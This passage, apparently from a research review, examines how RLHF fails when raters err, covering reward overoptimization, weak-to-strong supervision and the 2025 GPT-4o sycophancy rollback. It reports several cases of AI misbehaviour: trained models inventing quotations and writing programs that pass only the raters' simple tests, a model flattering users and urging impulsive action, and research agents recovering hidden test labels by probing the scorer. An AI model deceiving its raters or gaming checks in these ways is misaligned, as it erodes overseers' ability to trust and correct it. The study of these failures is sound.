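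In Beam Rider, the workers' majority picked the wrong video in more than a third of the pairs, yet the agent trained on their choices scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. The experiment measured only how well the workers judged the game, so it doesn't show whether the agent played better than they could.

Brown and colleagues also trained agents using demonstrations from human novices, ranked by score, in five games. The agents beat the best novice in three of them. In Video Pinball, for example, the agent scored 20,000 to the novice's 4,210. The agents did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, both of which involve navigating a maze.

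Most of the players these agents had to beat were weak, and none were experts. A weak player is much easier to outperform than a good one. Brown and colleagues compared their results with an earlier method from Ibarz and colleagues, which combined demonstrations with 3,400 preference labels. That method beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, but its demonstrations were on average 38 times better than the ones Brown and colleagues used.

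### Pooling many raters

Raters' mistakes need not carry over into the model. Suppose five people each judge a comparison correctly 73% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Exactly three of them will be right 28% of the time, exactly four 38% of the time, and all five 21% of the time. A majority is therefore right 87% of the time, more often than any single rater.

Developers rarely pay for five opinions on each pair, but a reward model can have a similar effect with one. Imagine a thousand pairs of summaries in which one summary leaves out the poster's question. Each pair goes to a single rater, and 73% of the raters choose the complete summary. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly will score the complete summary one point higher. Like the chess model that always plays the most popular move, it then favors the majority's choice every time, so it ranks all these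 pairs correctly, although the raters got 27% of them wrong.

In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, contractors agreed with the researchers 72% of the time on one set of comparisons. Taking the most common answer from three contractors raised agreement to 77%.

This is close to what independent mistakes would produce. If contractors and researchers are all equally accurate and err independently, each must be right about 83% of the time for any two to agree 72% of the time. A majority of three contractors would then be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, because the researcher also makes mistakes. But this calculation can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If contractors and researchers all preferred a confident but wrong summary, it would count their agreement as accuracy.

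On news summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with contractors 66.5% of the time, while contractors agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. The InstructGPT figures were similar. Pooling raters' judgments can in principle make a reward model more accurate than any one rater, but these measurements don't show that it did.

Reward models can also introduce their own mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues asked contractors to make small edits that improved a summary. When the edits made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. When the researchers optimised very hard against an early reward model, it eventually gave higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

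Pooling ratings doesn't remove errors that raters share. If five raters all misjudge the same 27% of comparisons, their majority is right 73% of the time, the same as each rater alone. Pooling can even lower accuracy, as when a bad chess move is popular. If each rater gets a certain kind of question right only 40% of the time, a majority of five independent raters gets it right 32% of the time.

### When checking is easier than producing

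It may seem strange that a separate reward model helps at all, because the comparisons contain a fixed amount of information about what people want. Fitting a reward model to them can't add information, and neither can generating new answers for the reward model to score.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove this intuition by comparing RLHF with DPO, whose objective is a rearrangement of RLHF's. If the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the available policies imply, and both methods optimise perfectly, they produce the same policy.

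In practice, adding a reward model can produce better results from the same human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts in two ways. Both started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same human comparisons and optimiser, but the optimiser trained on different pairs. One version used the human comparisons directly. For the other, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the human comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the second version's summaries. Its win rate stayed roughly 10 to 12 points higher when the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller shares of the human data.

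A round of this training, with no new human judgements, also improved a model already trained with DPO. More prompts don't seem to explain the improvement, because nearly tripling their number barely helped.

Swamy and colleagues think this happens because a good summary is easier to check than to write. A maze is a simpler example. Checking a route only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy that produces routes needs to know which way to turn at every junction it might reach. A network can learn the checking rule from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then computes the turns, and it has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple rule. DPO has to learn the turns from the comparisons themselves.

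Two results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the summarising model picked the best of many summaries about as well as a reward model as large as the summarising model. Reward models that scored a whole summary predicted held-out preferences better than those that computed the score from the probabilities of individual tokens, as DPO does.

The explanation also predicts that the advantage will disappear when checking is no easier than producing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first asked for two-word summaries, which require hardly any planning, and the advantage shrank to about one point at most. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure that counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference. A perfect checker for this measure has to know the reference summary, and a model that knows it can copy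 it out. The reward model gave no advantage here.

These are good tests because the prediction could easily have failed, but they cover only one task. For the two-word summaries, GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the results. The main comparison was with DPO, which already learns from preferences, rather than with copying demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues cite other studies that found a similar benefit in the latter comparison.

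Their result explains how a model can learn more from a given set of ratings than it would through direct training, but the reward model still gets all its information about people's preferences from the raters. If the raters can't check an answer either, using their ratings better won't help.

### Where recognition fails

The experiments with backflips, summaries and games are compatible with Silver and Sutton's point about strategies that raters undervalue. They count against the stronger claim that raters must already know a strategy or be able to carry it out. Raters' judgement limits the model when they see a better answer and fail to prefer it.

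Whether raters recognise good performance can depend on what they see. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Brown and colleagues' workers watched whole demonstrations of the same game, and the agent trained on their rankings did extremely well. In Enduro, short clips worked well, but workers who watched whole demonstrations ranked only 59% of the pairs correctly. The agent trained on their rankings scored practically nothing, while one trained on the same demonstrations with the correct ranking scored 587. The two studies differed in other ways, but people's ability to judge a game clearly varied.

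WebGPT's citations were meant to make good answers easier to recognize. A rater who knows nothing about a subject can still check whether a quoted page supports a claim, which is much quicker than researching the claim independently. The difficulty is then in judging whether the page is reliable. Nakano and colleagues also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. In one answer, it relied on a poor source to say that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues suspect that the problem was the unfamiliar kind of question, since the training questions hadn't been designed to mislead.

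If raters can't tell excellent answers from ordinary ones and approve 10% of each, a model that starts with 5% excellent answers stays at 5%, however many ratings it receives. If excellent answers look wrong to the raters, and they approve 5% of those but 10% of ordinary ones, fewer than 3% of the approved answers are excellent. The model would then become worse than the demonstrators it learned from, even though its ratings would go up.

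## What happens when raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one?

Random rating errors, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button, mostly cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, but systematic errors that raters share do not. If most raters like answers that sound confident, training on more comparisons teaches the reward model that bias more precisely instead of removing it.

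Suppose answer A is one point better than answer B, but B sounds more confident, and raters treat that as worth two points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, they will choose B 73% of the time. A reward model trained on a million such choices will score B one point above A, and it will predict the raters' choices very well. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that whenever each answer carries a fixed bonus for something like a familiar format, a single score equal to quality plus bonus fits the comparisons exactly, so nothing in the data reveals the problem.

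Raters can also miss a difference. When they split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious mistake that takes an hour to find. The Bradley–Terry formula treats both cases as a small difference in quality. More data helps if raters occasionally notice the mistake, but it is expensive. Xing calculates that if raters' choices respond a tenth as strongly to a difference in quality, finding out which answer is better takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

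Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C the worst. B and C have the same layout, so raters can easily see that B is better, and 62% choose B over C. A has a different layout that makes it hard to compare with the others, and only 52% choose it over each of them. If raters compare each pair 100 times, A wins 104 comparisons, B wins 110 and C wins 86. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B first.

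Xing found similar inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. No set of scores, one per model, could reproduce the votes, even allowing for sampling noise. Uneven attention would explain this, but so would users judging different models by different criteria.

### How harder selection favours the bonus

A bias that matters little in an average comparison can matter a great deal when a developer selects for high ratings. Suppose 89% of a model's answers are ordinary, with a quality of 5, and 10% are careful, with a quality of 8. The other 1% are bluffs with a quality of 2, but they sound so confident that raters give them a 9. Raters judge all the other answers correctly. The developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest rating.

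| Answers generated | Chance of keeping a bluff | Average rating | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Choosing the best-rated of 10 answers improves quality, because that answer is usually a careful one. A set of 100 is likely to include a bluff that raters score higher than any careful answer. The top rating keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so someone who looked only at the ratings would see steady progress. Reinforcement learning has the same effect, since it makes highly rated answers more probable.

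Selecting harder for high ratings doesn't always lower quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a case in which the rating is quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. If the curves are equally wide, average quality rises by half a point for every point gained in rating, however hard the developer selects. Quality falls in the example above because the very highest ratings belong to bad answers.

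### Optimising against a copy of the judge

To find out which of these happens in practice, researchers have to measure true quality at many points during optimisation, and paying people to do this is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge and defined its score as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of these for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

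In one set of experiments, the language model wrote n answers to each prompt and the proxy picked the best, a method called best-of-n. This moves the distribution of answers away from the original model by a KL divergence of

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed a simple law:

gold reward = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues found both by fitting the curve to their results. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which is usually also written β.

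With round values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.5d, so the gold score peaks at d = 2. The KL divergence there is 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers.

| Answers per prompt (n) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, the first ten answers provide most of the gain, and the decline after the peak is so slow that the gold score would return to its starting point only at around 24 million answers per prompt.

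Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the decline well, which is much better evidence for the formula than fitting it to all the results afterwards would have been.

One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A single sample rambled about mussels. The best of 10, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", which got a good gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado stirring up debris. The proxy scored it almost four times as high as the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. But single prompts don't follow the curve neatly, and the best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes with a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

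Under reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell, following a slightly different formula, d(α − β ln d). Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original than best-of-n did for the same gain, but its gold score peaked somewhat higher.

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

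The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the original model, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold labels in this experiment contain no mistakes, because the gold model's scores are treated as the truth. The decline comes entirely from the proxy being an imperfect copy of the gold model, which Karpathy considered the worse of the two faults in his imaginary AlphaGo. Gao and colleagues say they didn't capture the mismatch between what people choose and what they actually want. In real RLHF, the gold curve corresponds to the raters' approval. If the raters like confident bluffs, true quality could start to fall while their approval is still rising.

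Later experiments support the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It used GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of a gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

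Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. To measure the benefit of additional comparisons, they varied the number from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score rose very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If that trend continued, going from a million comparisons to about 11 billion would raise the peak only as much as going from a thousand to a million.

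Their theory explains this by treating training as a selection problem. Comparisons can identify good answers only among those they cover, and the best of a group of random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the group grows. The theory also implies that developers should let a model move further from its starting point only as they collect more comparisons. It simplifies greatly, since real reward models generalise between answers, but it fits the results closely.

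Aouad and colleagues also added random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels in the full dataset. The peak still rose along roughly the same kind of curve, although the fit was a little looser. This is good evidence that random mistakes, even very common ones, don't stop a model from improving. They didn't test the effect of a bias that all the labels share.

### Raters with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human raters on two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and raters had ten minutes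 to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases.

The raters were 35 people hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who had programmed in Python. They earned more for correct judgements. Wen and colleagues compared the models before and after reinforcement learning, using 250 questions for each task. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

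| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct than before, and in the first row the raters did worse than chance.

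The raters were making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on programs the models wrote after training than on those from before. The models' output had become harder to check. On the reading task, the trained models invented more plausible quotations and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Their programs had more tangled logic, so raters relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

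Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. The models' answers became more correct, while approval of them rose only slightly or fell. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the misleading behaviour.

The set-up has serious problems, though. No human ratings went into the reward for programming. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. They had noticed that raters mostly wrote simple tests, and this reward predicted raters' judgements nearly as well as one rater's judgements predicted another's. But it also strongly encourages the model to write programs that pass those two tests and fail the rest.

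For the reading task, Wen and colleagues list the question and the two options as the model's input during training, but not the passage. A model without the passage can't get better at understanding it, and would have to make up its quotations. But they also report that the model sometimes picked out real fragments of the passage, so it isn't clear what input it actually received.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims, although they didn't repeat the tests with human raters. They still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

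The human tests still show that a model trained on a bad enough reward can fool careful people who are trying to catch its mistakes. But the tests are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such models, and the error rates in the table shouldn't be taken as estimates for commercial models.

### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a more familiar result of biased ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for its source in human comparisons that Anthropic had released. The researchers labelled each answer with features, such as whether it was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also preferred truthful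 answers, other things being equal.

The bias in the data is fairly small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including this one and Chatbot Arena, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the size of the difference varied by dataset. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. So it would be wrong to say that human raters generally reward flattery.

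A small bias can still have large effects. If raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the flattering answer's reward is about 0.2 points higher under the Bradley–Terry formula. With InstructGPT's penalty weight of 0.02, the policy that maximizes the training objective would multiply the relative odds of the flattering answer by about 22,000, although actual training stops well short of that.

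This happened in a released product in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests included none specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update.

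OpenAI wrote this explanation of its own mistake within days, and the company had changed several things at once. The explanation still fits the theory well. Users rated answers before they knew whether the advice would turn out well, which is what Silver and Sutton mean by prejudgement. People could tell that something was wrong when they considered the model's behaviour as a whole, but ratings of individual answers had not shown this.

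### Using comparisons to repair the examples

If preference training teaches a model to exploit raters' mistakes, developers might do better to use the same comparisons differently. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested this in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, using unreliable demonstrations and comparisons. In most experiments, a small language model supplied both and a larger one learned from them. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

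The larger model did better than its supervisor after supervised fine-tuning, but it also learned many of the supervisor's mistakes. DPO was meant to correct them, but performance stayed flat or fell. When Ye and colleagues replaced the unreliable comparisons on the mathematics task with perfect ones, DPO worked.

A weak KL penalty let the model exploit errors in the comparisons. Strengthening the penalty prevented this but also kept the model close to the fine-tuned version, whose mistakes the model needed to unlearn.

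Their alternative, iterative label refinement, edits the model's training examples rather than the model itself. They split the demonstrations in half and fine-tune a separate model on each half. Each model then writes new answers to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen, so it can't repeat memorised mistakes. The supervisor compares each new answer with the original demonstration and keeps the preferred one in the dataset, with at most 15% of the examples changing per round. They then train a fresh model on the edited examples and repeat the process.

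This method beat DPO in all four settings with a small model as the supervisor. One likely reason is that a mistaken comparison does limited damage, since it puts one bad example into the dataset. In preference training, the same mistake becomes part of the objective being optimised. The comparisons were still necessary, because performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced examples without using the supervisor's judgments.

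They also tried it with people. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain what a random forest is, described a natural forest that doesn't appear on maps. Another worker later replaced this with the model's answer, which correctly described a machine learning method. Over two rounds, label refinement improved the model more than DPO did.

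These workers seem to have compared answers fairly well, even in a hurry. Ye and colleagues note that the results most resembled their simulations with poor demonstrations but reliable comparisons. They tested only DPO, so a pipeline with a separate reward model and PPO might do better. Label refinement also needs a supervisor who picks the better answer more than half the time, so if raters systematically prefer confident bluffs, the bluffs will gradually replace the good examples.

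### Plateau or decline

Silver and Sutton describe the limit on human feedback as a ceiling, which suggests that a model improves until it reaches a certain level and then stays there. This is roughly what happens if raters can't distinguish two kinds of answer at all, because their ratings then don't push the model towards either kind. Random errors don't impose such a ceiling, since more comparisons keep helping, though more and more slowly.

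When raters consistently prefer something other than quality, the more likely result is that answer quality rises and then falls. Early optimisation usually helps because it removes bad answers that raters do recognise. As fewer of those remain, more of the effect of further optimisation comes from errors in the ratings or in the reward model. Quality can still peak well above where it started, so biased ratings don't make RLHF useless.

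A developer who stops near the peak will see something like a plateau. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they could check against the gold score. With real raters who share a bias, approval is still rising when quality starts to fall, so the developer needs a better judge than the raters to know when to stop.

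## How can people supervise a model that knows more than they do?

If a model knows more than anyone who could rate it, its developer may be unable to find a better judge. Some researchers hope that a capable model will learn what its supervisor was trying to teach, rather than the supervisor's exact answers, because pretraining has already given it the right concept. Others try to improve the supervisor's judgement, for example by having a second model point out mistakes.

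### A small model teaching a large one

Testing whether a model has surpassed its supervisor is hard because it requires correct answers, and nobody can reliably answer the questions that matter most. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, avoided this problem by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels alone. The small model mislabeled many examples, but the researchers knew the correct labels, so they could check whether the large model had copied the mistakes.

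They also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three results:

PGR = (weakly supervised model − weak supervisor) / (fully supervised model − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the fully supervised model gets 80%, and the weakly supervised model gets 70%. The weakly supervised model has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A model that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

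PGR becomes meaningless when the gap is very small. If the supervisor scores 70.0%, the fully supervised model 70.1% and the weakly supervised model 71.5%, the PGR is 15. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports such values, about 15 and −13, for some models.

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest. They tried 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles, and reward modelling on the comparisons OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

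| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | A bonus for confident predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | More next-token training on the answers |

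The large models (the "students") almost always did better than their supervisors. The bonus for confidence encourages a student to keep its own prediction when it disagrees with the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the bonus raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Having the supervisor train a slightly larger model, which then trained a still larger one, helped in chess. The same method brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

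The poor result for reward modelling matters most here because human judgement enters RLHF at that step. Burns and colleagues list the reason for it as an open question, but some of their other experiments suggest a partial explanation. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true preferences often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it was learning the supervisor's mistakes. That can't be the whole explanation, since stopping training when accuracy peaked, which requires the correct labels, raised PGR by only about 0.05.

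The other clue is that PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when the student was given extra next-token training on the answers in the comparison data, good and bad alike, without being told which ones raters had preferred. Together with ideal stopping, this brought PGR for reward modelling to between 0.3 and 0.4, comparable to the other tasks. The base models may therefore have had a less accessible concept of "the answer that ChatGPT's raters would choose" than of a favourable film review. That seems plausible, because raters follow a company's instructions, which a base model would have had little opportunity to learn from the web. But people or stronger models had written some of the answers, so the extra training may also have given the student information that its supervisor lacked.

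Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it. They also gave two reasons why their experiments might be too optimistic. First, a language model is pretrained on an enormous amount of text about what people think, so human mistakes may be much easier for it to imitate than the mistakes of a small neural network. Larger student models in the experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which might not happen with human supervisors. Second, the pretraining text probably contained human answers to questions like those in the tests, and knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to bring out.

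One small test of the second concern used images. The student was a vision model that had learned from pictures without labels, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The student still did much better than AlexNet, so it seems a model can outperform its supervisor without having seen people perform the task.

A reward model's advantage over its weak supervisor can also shrink on data from another source. Le and colleagues trained student reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion, then tested them on comparisons that other groups had collected for the same broad purpose. One Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 1.5 percentage points on new comparisons from that dataset, but by only 0.5 on another harmlessness dataset.

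To improve this, they added a penalty for moving the student's internal activations away from those of the original model, much as RLHF's KL penalty keeps a model's answers close to the original model's. In one case, this raised the student's lead on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 points. In another, the student still did 2.6 points worse than its supervisor. In practice, a reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on, so results from a single dataset may overstate how well weak supervision works.

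### Why copying a worse teacher can help

A model trained to reproduce its supervisor's labels can become more accurate than the supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple case. For example, a network might learn to recognise dogs from pictures that show a dog's face, its tail or both. The supervisor labels every picture with a face correctly, but it is too simple to recognise tails, so it guesses when a picture shows only a tail.

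The student can recognise both faces and tails. From the pictures that show both, where the labels are right, it learns that tails go with dogs. The labels on the tail-only pictures are random, so they don't teach it anything different. The student then recognises a dog from its tail, which its supervisor can't do. This requires enough pictures that show both a face and a tail, and the supervisor's mistakes must not be systematic. If the supervisor had labelled every tail-only picture "cat", the student could have learned to make the same mistake.

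Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, a student of this kind can reach almost zero error on new examples while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. In their experiments, the student did better than its supervisor when training stopped early, but fell back to about the supervisor's level when it was trained until it matched every label.

Neither network in that analysis had any pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider harder tasks, for which success depends on pretraining. In their mathematical model, each example is a list of d numbers, and the correct label depends on a single direction in that d-dimensional space. The supervisor uses a somewhat wrong direction, and the student adjusts its own direction slightly after every example.

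A student that starts with a random direction makes almost no progress in training, even with correct labels. With 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the right one, and random variation between examples hides such a weak signal. Yao and colleagues represent pretraining by a simple calculation that finds the direction in which unlabelled examples vary most. If this direction is close enough to the right one, a student that starts there tends to get closer with training.

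From then on, the expected squared distance between the student's direction and the right one has an upper limit. Apart from a term that vanishes as d grows, the limit after T steps is

kᵀ × D₀ + (1 − kᵀ) × D∞

where k is slightly less than 1. The limit starts at D₀ and moves towards D∞, which is

D∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

In this formula, δ sets the size of each training step, G measures the noise in individual examples, μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the right direction, and φ caps the supervisor's bias. If D₀ is 0.6 and D∞ is 0.1, the limit falls to 0.35 when kᵀ reaches 0.5, and to 0.15 when it reaches 0.1. Smaller steps reduce the first part of D∞. The second part depends on the supervisor's bias, so longer training doesn't remove it. Halving φ would reduce it to a quarter.

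This is an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't prove that improvement has to stop at D∞. In simulations, though, well-initialised students quickly did better than their supervisor and then levelled off. With much more training, they slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's level, as in the experiments by Oh and colleagues. Someone therefore has to know when to stop training, as with a flawed reward model.

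Yao and colleagues then tested the idea on real language models: 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They trained each version to predict preferences, using labels from a model with about a billion parameters. The earliest versions did worse than their supervisors and later ones did better, but further pretraining eventually stopped helping.

These results support the claim that pretraining provides most of what makes the improvement possible, at least for these models. The theory is weaker evidence that pretraining is necessary, because Yao and colleagues chose tasks that no randomly initialised student could learn. They also found that weak supervision worked best on model versions where a simple classifier could already identify the preferences from the model's internal activations. This correlation is unsurprising because they froze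 the language models and trained only a simple classifier on top.

### Deciding which labels to believe

If a supervisor is sometimes wrong, a developer can try to train only on the labels that are probably right. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activations whether its answer was correct. They then trained the strong model on only the answers with the highest scores.

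On general knowledge questions, their weakest supervisor, OLMo 2 1B, got 43.1% right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on a random selection of the weak labels, 80.9% after training on the trusted ones, and 81.2% after training on correct ones. Trusted labels were almost as good as correct ones here. PGR can overstate how much a method helps. The 13-billion-parameter model had a PGR of 0.81 before it had learned anything from its supervisor, because it was already much better than the supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement over the untrained student.

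On a hard mathematics test, the supervisor solved only 4% of the problems and Qwen3-4B solved 10.9%. Training Qwen3-4B on the supervisor's most trusted answers to other problems raised its score to 22.0%, compared with 22.9% when it was trained on correct answers. Training on randomly selected answers raised it to 19.6%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing which answers to trust.

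The small network first has to learn from questions with known answers what a correct answer looks like. These can be easier questions from a different test, but the method worked less well when the type of task changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess. The method could help in fields where people can answer the easy questions but not the hard ones, and is less promising where they can't reliably answer any.

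In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. The nine agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, could each propose ideas, write code, train models and share findings with the others. The strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

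Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. If this result also held for large models, a supervisor's mistakes would hardly matter.

The comparison favours the agents, though. The two researchers only tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also have their predictions for the test questions scored as often as they liked, so they could train many versions and keep whichever happened to score best. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the mathematics task, agents discovered that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, which let them ignore the supervisor.

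Better evidence comes from tasks the agents hadn't used while developing their methods. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding, although the researchers retuned its settings. Another worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. This was not the method that had reached 0.97 but one that had reached 0.78. It treats the base model's opinion as a prior and the weak label as evidence, then combines them using Bayes' rule. For example, suppose the base model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but a supervisor who is right 70% of the time chooses B. The probability that A is better is then

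(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so the method overrules the supervisor. If the base model had given A only a 52% chance, the result would have been 0.32, and the supervisor's choice would have stood.

On Sonnet 4, the method improved accuracy by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. The researchers found that the base model's preferences between the answers in Anthropic's data were too slight to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited these preferences in the wrong way, since they only had the model choose A or B without reasoning first. So far, the method has achieved near-perfect recovery only with two small models on a few datasets.

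### Leaving out the labels

If the strong model already has the right concept, the supervisor's labels may do more harm than good. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained models on labels the models had generated themselves. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that fit together well.

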